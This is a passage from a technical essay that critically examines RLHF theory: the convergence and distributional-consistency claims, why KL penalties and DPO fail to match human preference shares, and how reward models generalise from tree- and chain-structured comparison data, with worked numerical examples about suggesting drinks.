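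So far the argument shows only that the gap settles near its own mean. That mean is near the human gap only if the reward model is unbiased. The appendix says this holds "approximately", because the reward model roughly represents a posterior estimate of the human reward. The theorem depends on this assumption but doesn't list it. A reward model that scored every answer zero, whatever the comparisons, would have no variance, and the policy would suggest each drink a third of the time. Similarly, a fixed bias towards long answers would remain however many comparisons people made.

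The independence assumption matters too. Suppose one set of comparisons gave two answers scores of 1 and 2, and another set gave them scores of 2 and 4. Either score would determine the other, so the conditional variance would be zero, but the gap between the scores would be 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The proof then turns to the policy. The same algebra that produced the tilted distribution gives the optimum of the entropy objective:

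p_LM(y) = exp(r_RM(y)/β) / Z

Qiu and colleagues show that if every reward is close to its human value, so is every probability. By direct calculation, if no reward is off by more than ε, the numerator and Z each change by a factor of at most exp(ε/β), so each probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β).

This step requires every reward to be accurate at once, but Chebyshev's inequality covers only one pair at a time. The paper therefore assumes that the set of answers is finite, which is enough in the limit. But the set is so large that, for the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, adding up the Chebyshev bounds would require a variance below ε²/10¹¹². No realistic dataset could achieve that, and another part of the appendix assumes that answers far outnumber comparisons. The problem looks repairable, because a variance of ε²/550 would be enough if the errors followed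 a normal distribution.

The constants in the main text are also inconsistent. The definition of p_H uses exp(βr), but the entropy objective has its maximum at exp(r/β), and the two agree only at β = 1. The proof in the appendix uses exp(r/β) for both, which makes the theorem hold for any positive β. With the main text's version and β = 0.5, the optimum would be p_H raised to the fourth power and rescaled, and the drinks would get probabilities of 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03.

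In practice, the theorem requires the entropy weight to match the scale of the rewards. If reward differences are log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the weight must be 1.

### Reconstructing the drinks

With exact rewards and an entropy weight of 1, the policy reproduces the human shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Now suppose the reward model underrates tea by 0.3. Tea's exponential falls from 2 to about 1.48, and the probabilities become 0.45 for coffee, 0.33 for tea and 0.22 for water. The error also raises the probabilities of coffee and water by about 12% each, although their rewards are correct relative to each other. One could measure the reconstruction error as the divergence from the human shares, KL(p_H ‖ p_LM), which is about 0.011.

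### How far the analogy goes

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reduce errors like this one. In RLHF, neither the reward model's training nor the policy's measures the distance between p_LM and p_H, so neither provides a signal that the policy suggests tea too rarely. Developers may correct the reward for tea by collecting new comparisons of the policy's answers, but those comparisons still train the reward model only to predict people's choices.

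The bottleneck is also in a different place: the number of noisy comparisons limits the reconstruction. Exact rewards would lose no information, because a reward function has a number for every answer, just as p_H does. For the drinks, p_H has two free numbers because the three probabilities must sum to one, and the rewards have two because adding a constant to all three changes nothing. By the theorem, the loss from noisy comparisons disappears as comparisons accumulate. The autoencoder for pairs of numbers, by contrast, would return (3.4, 6.8) for (3, 7) after any amount of training.

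Real reward models have limited capacity. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion. This limited capacity comes closer to an autoencoder's narrow code, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because it assumes that the reward model can represent r_H.

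An ordinary encoder also receives the whole input, whereas the encoder in RLHF receives only judgements about pairs of answers that a model generated. If the reference model generates both drinks in a pair, only 18% of pairs compare water with something else. An answer that the model gives once in a million attempts will almost never appear, so its score depends on how the reward model extrapolates from other answers. The variance condition covers every pair of answers, so it assumes that this extrapolation eventually becomes reliable for all answers.

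The most serious difference is that nobody observes p_H. An image autoencoder can be checked by comparing its output with the original image, but in RLHF the original is a theoretical construct that can be identified from people's choices only under assumptions about noise. Suppose that people pick coffee over water two times in three. This fits a p_H that favours coffee 2:1 with a noise scale of 1, and fits equally well a p_H that favours coffee 4:1 with a noise scale of 2. Recording more of these choices can't distinguish between the two.

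The distribution p_H describes how often an idealised person would *give* each answer, but the data record which answers people *choose*, and the two may differ. For example, someone might usually write short replies and still prefer long ones from an assistant. The paper connects giving and choosing through what it calls a straightforward generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model, but offers no evidence that the two agree.

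Qiu and colleagues call the reward model a finite-sample Bayes estimator of the human reward. Statistical estimation seems to describe the theorem better than an autoencoder does, since the procedure estimates r_H from noisy data and then converts the estimate into probabilities with a fixed formula. The autoencoder picture is still useful for separating errors in learning the reward from errors in turning it into a policy.

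### Standard RLHF uses a different decoder

In the theorem, the policy receives only an entropy bonus. The KL penalty in standard RLHF contains the same bonus, plus a term that favours answers likely under the reference model. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), an early paper on training dialogue models, split the penalty into these two parts and compared the first to an entropy bonus.

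Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two parts separate weights: α for entropy and β for agreement with the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Standard RLHF sets α = β, which gives the tilted distribution. The theorem's decoder keeps the entropy weight and sets the reference weight to zero. The table compares the two for the drinks, with all nonzero weights equal to 1.

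| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference shares | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Entropy bonus, exact rewards | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Entropy bonus, tea underrated by 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| KL penalty, exact rewards | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| KL penalty, tea underrated by 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

For these drinks, replacing the decoder does more damage than misjudging tea. Better data can't fix this, because the rewards in the fourth row are already exact.

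The two decoders agree only if the reference model gives every answer the same probability. In that case log π_ref is constant, and adding a constant to the objective doesn't move its maximum. But a uniform reference model for text would produce random tokens, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply to RLHF as developers practise it.

The usual penalty weights create a further mismatch. According to Slocum and colleagues, β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model is neutral between them, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. So if the rewards are log-odds, even a uniform reference wouldn't produce distributional consistency at these settings.

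Qiu and colleagues used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and measured how often a judge preferred the resulting answers, so their experiments don't test the theorem's claim about frequencies.

One reason to keep the reference model is that senseless answers vastly outnumber sensible ones. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ senseless continuations for every sensible one. Without the reference model, and with an entropy weight of 1, the sensible ones would get half of the total probability only if their reward were higher by ln 10¹⁰⁰ ≈ 230. Comparisons could never establish such a gap, because even with a gap of 10, the worse answer wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The reference model rules out most senseless text without any comparisons.

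The KL penalty also limits how much the model can exploit errors in the reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) reports that online training with only an entropy bonus often overoptimised where KL-penalised training stayed stable.

An intermediate decoder with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives the drinks about 0.43, 0.40 and 0.18, fairly close to the human shares. But the smaller exponent on π_ref also weakens the protection against senseless text. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best somewhere between the standard setting and α = 1. They suggest that some disagreement between raters is random error, in which case giving extra weight to the majority removes noise. If they are right, a policy that matched the observed shares exactly would reproduce raters' mistakes along with their preferences.

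### Do the results carry over to DPO?

Qiu and colleagues say their results "naturally transfer to DPO" because DPO directly implements the optimal solution of RLHF. This is true at most in a narrow sense.

DPO's solution is the tilted distribution, so the theorem's conclusion about p_H fails for DPO as it does for standard RLHF. A loss without a reference model would fit the theorem better. Çağatan and Akgün derive one by solving the entropy optimum for the reward, which replaces DPO's log ratio with α log π(y | x). p_H minimises this loss when α = 1 and there are unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of all answers. They show that SimPO, an existing method, amounts to this loss with a length correction and a fixed margin between preferred and rejected answers.

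Even the weaker claim, that DPO and RLHF reach the same tilted distribution, depends on what the networks can represent. Shi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the two methods do equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy can't represent its target, and DPO does at least as well if only the reward model can't.

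*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes a limited policy worse. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the reference model is uniform, and the policy has a single adjustable number θ. The answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the probability of the first answer always lowers that of the second, which is the best. If nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ because the first usually wins. At β = 10, θ ends up near 0.1, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with exact rewards would lower θ instead. Neither more comparisons in the same proportions nor less noisy ones would help DPO.

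The reference model here is uniform, which is the only case where the decoder in Qiu and colleagues' theorem matches the KL-penalised one. Even then, their result does not carry over to DPO, because DPO's outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

The methods also learn at different speeds. Shi and colleagues study a reward that depends on only k out of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can achieve an error of roughly k log d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are 1,000 and about 69, ignoring constants. Most of Qiu and colleagues' theory concerns how quickly uncertainty falls as data accumulate, so it doesn't automatically apply to a method that learns at a different speed.

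Finally, DPO's loss depends only on the answers that appear in comparisons. If people compare coffee with tea, split evenly, and never see water, the loss is lowest when coffee keeps its original 2:1 odds over tea. A policy that gives coffee, tea and water probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 achieves this, but so does one that gives them 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. In RLHF, the penalty would discourage a move to 97% water unless the reward model greatly overrated water. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues more generally that DPO may produce answers outside the range of the reference model, while RLHF avoids this by applying its penalty to the policy's own samples.

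### Testing distributional consistency

The closest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different ratios of α to β and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Increasing the relative weight on entropy made the model's probabilities better calibrated, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This supports the idea that standard training concentrates probability too much. But calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, while the theorem is about how often people prefer each answer.

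A direct test could use prompts with a short list of possible answers. Researchers would first ask a large group of people to choose from the full list, to measure preference shares without using the training comparisons. They would then collect sets of pairwise comparisons from the same population (for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons), train a reward model on each set, and train a policy against each reward model with a matching entropy weight. Finally, they would sample each policy 10,000 times to estimate every answer's frequency with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

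If the account is right, the total variation distance between the sampled frequencies and the human shares (half the sum of the absolute differences) should shrink towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. Policies trained with the standard penalty provide a control. For the drinks at β = 1, their distance should level off at about 0.23, however much data the reward model receives.

If the entropy-trained policies also levelled off above zero, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would be false for these prompts, and two checks would help to find it. If the reward gaps differed from the logarithms of the measured share ratios, that would suggest a problem with the reward model, or that people choose differently from a list than from a pair. If the sampled frequencies weren't proportional to exp(r_RM), that would suggest a problem with policy training. The researchers could also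 ask a separate group to write their own answers. If the frequencies of those answers differed from those of the choices, p_H couldn't describe both what people write and what they choose, and a model could match only one of them.

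## How a reward model generalises from a limited set of comparisons

A reward model has to score every possible answer, but people compare very few of them, so the model scores nearly every answer based on comparisons of other answers. The convergence theorem assumes that the resulting uncertainty falls to zero as the number of comparisons grows. Qiu and colleagues also work out how fast it falls.

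Giving each answer a single score helps a reward model generalise from limited comparisons. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a toy example with K answers, in which people judge every pair equally often. A reward model estimates each answer's score from all K − 1 pairs that include it, while a model that learns each pair separately uses only that pair's judgements. The reward model therefore has a smaller bound on its errors. But this pooling helps only with answers that appear in some comparison. To score the rest, the reward model needs information from pretraining about which answers resemble each other.

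### Answers as a network

Qiu and colleagues combine the two sources of information in an "induced Bayesian network". The network covers one prompt, and each possible answer is a node. An edge between two answers means that the reward of one is informative about the reward of the other.

A comparison edge joins two answers that someone has compared. Given the reward of one answer, the reward of the other follows a logistic distribution centred on the known reward plus or minus the gap that person judged between the two answers.

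A similarity edge joins two answers whose rewards tend to go together before any comparisons are taken into account. Formally, reward functions are drawn at random from those that a fine-tuned copy of the pretrained model could express, and two answers get an edge if the mutual information between their rewards across these draws exceeds a fixed cutoff. In the network, given the reward of one answer, the reward of the other again follows a logistic distribution, this time centred on the same value, so similar answers are expected to be equally good.

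Edges can form paths, and preferences add along a path. In the paper's illustration, someone prefers the statement "Python is best language ever" to the same statement about Java by 10 units, and the Java statement to one about C by 5, which implies a preference for Python over C of about 15. Variances also add along a path if the errors on its edges are independent. The inference distance between two answers is the smallest total variance of any path between them.

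Qiu and colleagues use this distance as a proxy for a trained reward model's uncertainty about the gap between two answers. They reason that any comparison the model violates produces a gradient, so a model that has finished training satisfies all the comparisons jointly, much as ideal inference on the network would. This is only an analogy, since nothing guarantees that a reward model trained by gradient descent combines evidence in the ideal way.

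### A network of five drinks

Suppose the possible answers to "Suggest a drink" are coffee, espresso, tea, green tea and water, with four links between them. If evaluators grade the strength of their preference with a noise scale of 1, the average of k judgements of a pair has a variance of about 3/k.

| Link | Source | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and espresso | Similarity | 0.4 |
| Tea and green tea | Similarity | 0.3 |
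| Coffee and tea | 30 judgements | 0.1 |
| Tea and water | 15 judgements | 0.2 |

Nobody has compared espresso with anything, so its path to water runs through coffee and tea. The inference distance is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.84. If the judgements put coffee level with tea, and tea ahead of water by 0.69, then espresso's estimated lead over water is also 0.69, with roughly one chance in five that water is the better answer. For coffee against water, the distance is 0.3 and the chance is about one in ten. More judgements about coffee, tea and water could not reduce espresso's distance from water below 0.4, the distance of its similarity link to coffee.

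The average distance over all ten pairs is 0.42. A developer who can collect 15 more judgements could use them to repeat the comparison of tea with water, which would lower the average to 0.38. Using them to compare espresso with water instead would lower it to 0.35, because this new link would shorten several paths at once.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that two properties of the data govern how efficiently training recovers a reward function. Connectivity is how well the comparisons link the answers, and margin is how far apart the answers are in reward. Margin matters because an estimation error reverses a ranking only if it exceeds the gap in reward between the two answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses how both properties change when the preferred answer in each pair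 is the best of N samples.

The drinks example also shows that the inference distance tends to overstate uncertainty, because its definition counts only the best path between two items. After the new comparison, espresso and water have a direct link with a variance of 0.2 as well as the old path with a variance of 0.7. Combining the two would reduce the variance to about 0.16, but the inference distance is 0.2.

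The assumption that similar answers are equally good on average seems more doubtful. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When a prompt asks for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scores variants of "Love" highest, while the model built on Meta's Llama favours variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and they traced it to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to these words.

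This supports the idea that pretraining shapes how comparisons generalise. But a similarity edge adds only variance, whereas Christian and colleagues found that base models are biased in particular directions. A reward model can be wrong about espresso because it has too little evidence or because its base model was already biased towards espresso, and the inference distance captures only the first kind of error.

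### Measuring a task's diversity

Real tasks have too many answers for anyone to draw the network, so Qiu and colleagues summarise its similarity edges with a structural function, F(M). They divide the answers into M groups of roughly equal size, keeping each group's members as close together as possible. F(M) is the largest average distance within any group, counting only paths along similarity edges. F(1) is therefore the average distance across the whole task, which the paper calls I.

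For example, suppose that 1,000 answers form a line, each similar only to its neighbours, with a variance of 0.03 per step. Two random answers are about 333 steps apart, so I is about 10. Cutting the line into ten segments reduces the average distance within a segment to about 1, so F(M) is roughly I/M. Suppose instead that every answer is similar to one central answer, with a variance of 0.5. Any two of the others are then a distance of 1 apart however they are grouped, so F(M) stays constant.

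The paper treats a steeply falling F as the sign of a diverse and complex task, whose answers lie in many separate regions. This label can mislead because, for the same I, a steeper F makes uncertainty fall faster as comparisons accumulate. The "diverse" task is therefore harder only if its I is much larger.

### Independent answers and shared openings

The theory compares two ways of producing answers for people to judge. In what the paper calls chain-based data, the model writes each answer independently, while in tree-based data, answers branch from shared openings. For example, two answers to a request for help with a strawberry smoothie might share the same list of ingredients and differ only in the blending instructions.

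With chain data, a path between any two answers alternates between comparisons and crossings within groups of similar answers. If n comparisons connect M groups at random, a typical path needs about log M / log(n/M) comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons and 1,000 groups, that is between two and three. Crossing a smaller group adds less uncertainty, but smaller groups require more steps, so the bound on uncertainty comes from the group size that best balances the two effects.

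For tree data, the paper assumes B subtrees with B answers each. It treats answers as very similar if they share a subtree and entirely dissimilar otherwise. A path then makes long crossings only at its two ends, between an arbitrary answer and a nearby subtree. The other crossings are short because they stay within subtrees. The disadvantage is that all the comparisons concern answers near the same B openings, which may be far from the answer in question.

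These paths give upper bounds on the average inference distance. In the table, "stays large" means crossing a group continues to add at least a fixed amount of variance, and "shrinks to zero" means there is enough data for this variance to disappear.

| Structural function | Variance of similarity paths | Bound for chain data | Bound for tree data | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I × M^(−α), with 0 < α < 1 | Stays large | I (log n)^(1+α) / (n^α log log n) | I (log n)^(2α) / n^α | Tree |
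| I × M^(−α), with 0 < α < 1 | Shrinks to zero | I^(2/(2+α)) / n^(α/(2+α)) | Chain bound × (log n)^(2α/(2+α)) | Chain |
| I × (log M)^(−α) | Either | I / (log n)^α | Same | Neither |
| Falls more slowly than any power of log M | Either | Roughly F(√n) | Same | Neither |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that tree data have an advantage when the task is diverse and comparisons are scarce. At 20,000 comparisons and α = 0.5, ignoring constant factors, the chain bound is about 1.4 times the tree bound in the first row, while the tree bound is about 2.5 times the chain bound in the second row.

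Trees' advantage in the first row is also fragile. At α = 0.8, the chain bound is smaller at 20,000 comparisons, and the tree bound becomes smaller again only when n has more than 100,000 digits. All the entries are upper bounds, so a smaller value for one kind of data doesn't prove that its actual uncertainty is lower.

For a fixed task, the first row eventually stops applying as comparisons accumulate. I stays the same, so the variance of crossing a group falls below the noise in a comparison, and the second row applies. The convergence theorem requires uncertainty to vanish. In a diverse task, this happens only in the second row, where chains have the lower bound. If the theory is right, trees help a developer who has little data, but not one trying to approach the limit the theorem describes.

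These rates concern the average pair of answers, but the convergence theorem requires the uncertainty to vanish for every pair. Qiu and colleagues' inference from the rates that both kinds of data satisfy the theorem therefore doesn't quite follow. If F is constant, as with the single central answer, even the bound on the average never reaches zero.

### The experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested tree data on conversation (HH-RLHF), grade-school mathematics (GSM-8K) and dialogue summarisation (DialogSum). They started from Alpaca-7B for conversation and from fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B for the other two tasks. For each task they built a chain dataset and a tree dataset of about 20,000 pairs each, labelled by GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model. GPT-4 then judged the policies' answers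 to new prompts.

| Task | Chain beats starting model | Tree beats starting model | Tree beats chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| Summarisation | 58% | 66% | 58% |

On the mathematics test set, where correct answers are known, accuracy was 36% for the starting model, 41% after DPO, 43% with the chain reward model and 51% with the tree reward model. This is probably the strongest result, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's ratings of the answers.

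A second experiment replaced PPO with rejection sampling. Alpaca-7B wrote N answers to each training prompt, with N from 4 to 512. The reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on those answers. As N grew, the win rate against the original model kept rising with the tree reward model but hardly changed with the chain reward model. Picking the best of 512 answers depends on fine distinctions among the top few, so the tree reward model seems to make these distinctions better. Tree reward models trained on comparisons that included unfinished answers did worse than those trained only on complete answers.

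These experiments test how efficiently a reward model learns from comparisons. They don't show how often a policy gives each answer, since a policy could win 74% of comparisons while giving the same answer every time.

The experiments are also a weak test of the network theory, which concerns very many comparisons for a single prompt. With two branches per node and a maximum depth of three, a tree contains at most eight complete answers, which form only 28 pairs. The reward model had to generalise mostly across prompts, which the theory doesn't cover. The researchers trained tree reward models on 21,000, 42,000 and 85,000 comparisons, and results improved with more data. But without chain models trained on the same amounts of data, we can't tell whether chains eventually catch up.

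The two datasets differed in more than their structure. GPT-4 saw the shared opening of a tree pair as context and judged only the parts that differed, whereas it judged chain answers in full. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the text is, was 1.2 throughout for chain answers but started at 1.4 for trees and fell with depth. Answer lengths differed as well:

| Task | Chain answers | Tree answers, whole | Tree answers, differing part |
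|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 427 | 364 | 316 |
| Mathematics | 325 | 282 | 245 |
| Summarisation | 152 | 177 | 151 |

Qiu and colleagues count the shorter text as a benefit because it gives annotators less to read, but it might also explain the win rates. GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to watch for verbose or redundant answers, so a reward model trained on shorter text might produce policies whose answers GPT-4 preferred. The tree's advantage was largest in conversation, where its answers were shorter, and smallest in summarisation, where they were longer. Three tasks are too few to establish whether length explains the win rates, and it seems a less likely explanation for the eight extra points of accuracy in mathematics.

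The choice of pairs can also affect what a reward model learns, however much data it has. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, training converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. Tree and chain data weight the pairs differently, so reward models trained on them might converge to different approximations.

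A cleaner experiment would show one group of annotators only the parts where the tree answers differ and another group the same answers in full. It would also match the chain answers to the tree answers in length and temperature. To test the network itself, researchers could train many reward models on separate samples of comparisons for one prompt and measure how much the reward gap between two answers varies across the models. The gap should vary more when only long paths connect the two answers. Qiu and colleagues note that experiments could in principle determine the network's structure, but leave this to future work.

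### Bounds that include the policy

The network describes uncertainty about an average pair of answers, but a trained policy concentrates on particular answers. Many bounds on reward models do not account for this concentration. For instance, *VRM* (2026) bounds how often a reward model misranks new pairs from the same distribution as its training data. Two other theories from 2026 instead bound the error in the policy's objective.

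Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare a policy's measured score with its true value, which is the penalised objective under the true reward. They allow any form of reward model but assume rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their bound on the difference between the score and the true value is the sum of three errors.

Sampling error comes from measuring the score on a limited number of prompts and answers, and it shrinks as either number grows. Developers often cap extreme values of log(π/π_ref) to keep training stable. This changes the objective and causes clipping error, which more data don't remove.

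Reward-shift error arises because the reward model learned from one distribution of answers and the policy produces another. It is at most

C × √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. If the prompts are the same and the compared answers came from the reference model, C² is the average over prompts of Σ π(y | x)²/π_ref(y | x). C equals 1 when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge.

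The three original drinks have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that copies the human shares has C ≈ 1.10, and one that always suggests water has C ≈ 3.16. If √L is 0.05, the average reward could be wrong by up to about 0.055 for the first policy and 0.16 for the second.

The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful as RLHF changes a model more. In an earlier example, the tilt raised the probability of a successful answer from one in 100 million to 83%. In that case, C is about 8,300, so unless √L is below about 0.00012, the bound exceeds 1, the largest error possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

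Tang and colleagues derive practical rules from the other terms. With 10,000 prompts, one answer to each and 95% confidence, a developer should clip about the most extreme 6% of log ratios. If processing a new prompt takes eight times the resources of generating another answer, four answers per prompt minimise the main sampling terms. The theory gives no such rule for the number of preference labels, which affects the bound only through L and C. The paper supports its rules with proofs rather than experiments.

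*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes much stronger assumptions. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and that the true reward of each answer is available during training. Its n therefore counts prompts, not comparisons. It also assumes that the part of any answer's features not covered by the training prompts shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

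The analysis relies on algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the policy's score on any prompt, the policy can't have overfitted much. The policy that is optimal on n training prompts provably falls short of the best policy by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Training for T steps adds a term of T^(−1/4) to this shortfall if every step uses all the prompts, and T^(−1/8) if each step uses only one. Ignoring constants, matching the 1/√n rate with 1,000 prompts would take a million steps that use all the prompts, or a trillion that use one each.

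In simulations with 7 to 22 prompts and two answers to each, the shortfall shrank at about the predicted rate. Li and colleagues emphasise that their bound doesn't depend on the number of features, but their coverage assumption does. With two answers per prompt, comparisons on n prompts can cover at most n independent directions in the feature space. The simulations had 24 or 32 directions, so even the largest training set left some uncovered.

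## Whether output frequencies match human preferences

However well a reward model generalises, the policy's output frequencies also depend on the penalty used in training. Xiao and colleagues ask which penalty would give the right frequencies. They call a policy preference matching if it gives every answer the share that the reward model implies:

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

For the drinks, these shares are 0.4 for coffee, 0.4 for tea and 0.2 for water. The definition compares the policy with the reward model, not with people, so a policy could satisfy it perfectly even if the reward model is poor.

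### Deriving the penalty

Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R of the policy's own probability to the reward, and look for every R that makes the matching policy optimal:

maximise E[r(x, y) + R(π(y | x))]

They assume that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum. Each prompt is then a separate problem. With k possible answers, the objective for one prompt is Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), where the probabilities πᵢ sum to one. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same for every answer:

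rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ R′(πᵢ) = constant

In a matching policy, each reward equals log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

Differentiating once more produces what Xiao and colleagues call the preference matching differential equation:

π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The left side of the equation before it is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and then dividing by π gives the solution:

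R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects training, because C₁ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, and the average of C₂/π is Σ π × C₂/π = kC₂, which is also fixed. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the entropy, so the penalty must be an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. Conversely, this bonus produces the matching policy π*, because the objective then equals a constant minus KL(π ‖ π*), by the algebra behind the tilted distribution.

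The derivation uses the same constant for every value of π, although the constant could depend on the rewards. This is justified with three or more answers, because a small enough probability can appear in the same policy as any other, so all probabilities must share one constant. With two answers, other functions also work, but they only add a constant to the objective.

The result depends on the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues also give a formula for the case where preference shares are proportional to some other increasing function g(r), but it seems to hold only when the values of g already sum to one. For example, if g(r) = r and two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, their shares should be 2/3 and 1/3. But the formula gives R(π) = −π/2, and the optimal policy then always gives the better answer. With the exponential, rescaling the shares only shifts every reward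 by the same amount, so the values don't have to sum to one.

### Why standard RLHF fails the condition

Xiao and colleagues show that if R can differ between answers, only C₂ may vary with the answer, while C₁ must stay constant. The KL penalty corresponds to R(π) = −β log π + β log π_ref(y). At β = 1 the first term is correct, but log π_ref(y) takes the place of C₁ and varies between answers. Standard RLHF therefore does not match the preferences of even a perfect reward model, unless the reference model is uniform and β is 1.

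For two answers, the size of the error has a simple formula. The trained model's share of an answer is proportional to

reference share × reward share

where the reward share is exp(r/β) divided by its sum over the two answers. At β = 1 this is the share of people who prefer the answer. In terms of odds, the formula is a multiplication. Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer, which is odds of 7:3. If the reference model favours it 90 to 10, the trained odds are 7:3 times 9:1, or 21:1, and the model gives that answer about 95% of the time. If the reference model favours it 20 to 80, the odds are 7:12 and the share is about 37%. People's preferences and the reward model are identical in the two cases, yet the trained model reverses the majority in one of them.

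The table extends the example to smaller values of β.

| Reference share | Trained share, β = 1 | β = 0.38 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 98.8% | 99.998% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 37% | 70% | 99.9% |

At β = 0.38, the model with the 20% reference share happens to match the 70% human preference, but the shares in the other two rows move further from 70%. A developer could therefore tune β to correct one prompt, but not all of them with the same value.

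Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference has almost no effect on the trained model's outputs. They trace it to the reference model. If the reference model assigns 99% probability to an answer that only 30% of people prefer, the trained model still assigns it about 98% at β = 1. A small β can also cause collapse, as the table's last column shows, because it gives nearly all the probability to the majority's answer, whichever answer the reference model made more likely.

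Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not help. An f-divergence is the average, under the reference model, of a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref. For any f, the optimal policy gives each answer either zero probability or π_ref(y) multiplied by a function of the answer's reward. Changing f changes only that function, so coffee stays twice as likely as tea. The exception for a uniform reference model also disappears under other f-divergences, because only the KL divergence makes the function exponential. Stopping training early doesn't help much either, since it leaves the policy closer to the same biased reference.

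Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the reward model, doesn't produce matching either. It trains the policy to win comparisons against the strongest opposing policy. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model without ties, the answer with the highest reward beats every other answer in most comparisons, so the standard version of the method gives that answer every time. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider replacing the win rate with other payoffs, and prove that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy. Three of the five authors also worked on the preference matching paper.

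### From three drinks to all possible text

Xiao and colleagues first trained models with the pure entropy bonus, and the text was often unreadable. They report perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a rough number of equally likely options. On 12,500 test prompts, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a perplexity of about 2,344 after this training and about 7 after standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

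The theory predicts the OPT result, because senseless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and no reward model penalises them enough. The Llama result looks better but is harder to reconcile with the theory. The optimum depends only on the reward model, and it would consist mostly of senseless text unless the rewards for such text were hundreds of units lower than those for sensible text. Llama's training therefore probably ended far from the optimum.

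Counting each string separately also distorts the probabilities of sensible answers. If the model can suggest coffee in two equally liked wordings, each with an exponentiated reward of 2, exact matching gives coffee 4/7 of the probability, or 57%, instead of 40%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, discusses such near-duplicates as "clones", which can also distort the reward model. The tilted distribution avoids this problem because the reference model corrects for the number of ways to express an answer, a correction that pure matching lacks. If the reference model divides its 0.6 for coffee between two wordings, their total after the tilt is the same as it would be for a single wording.

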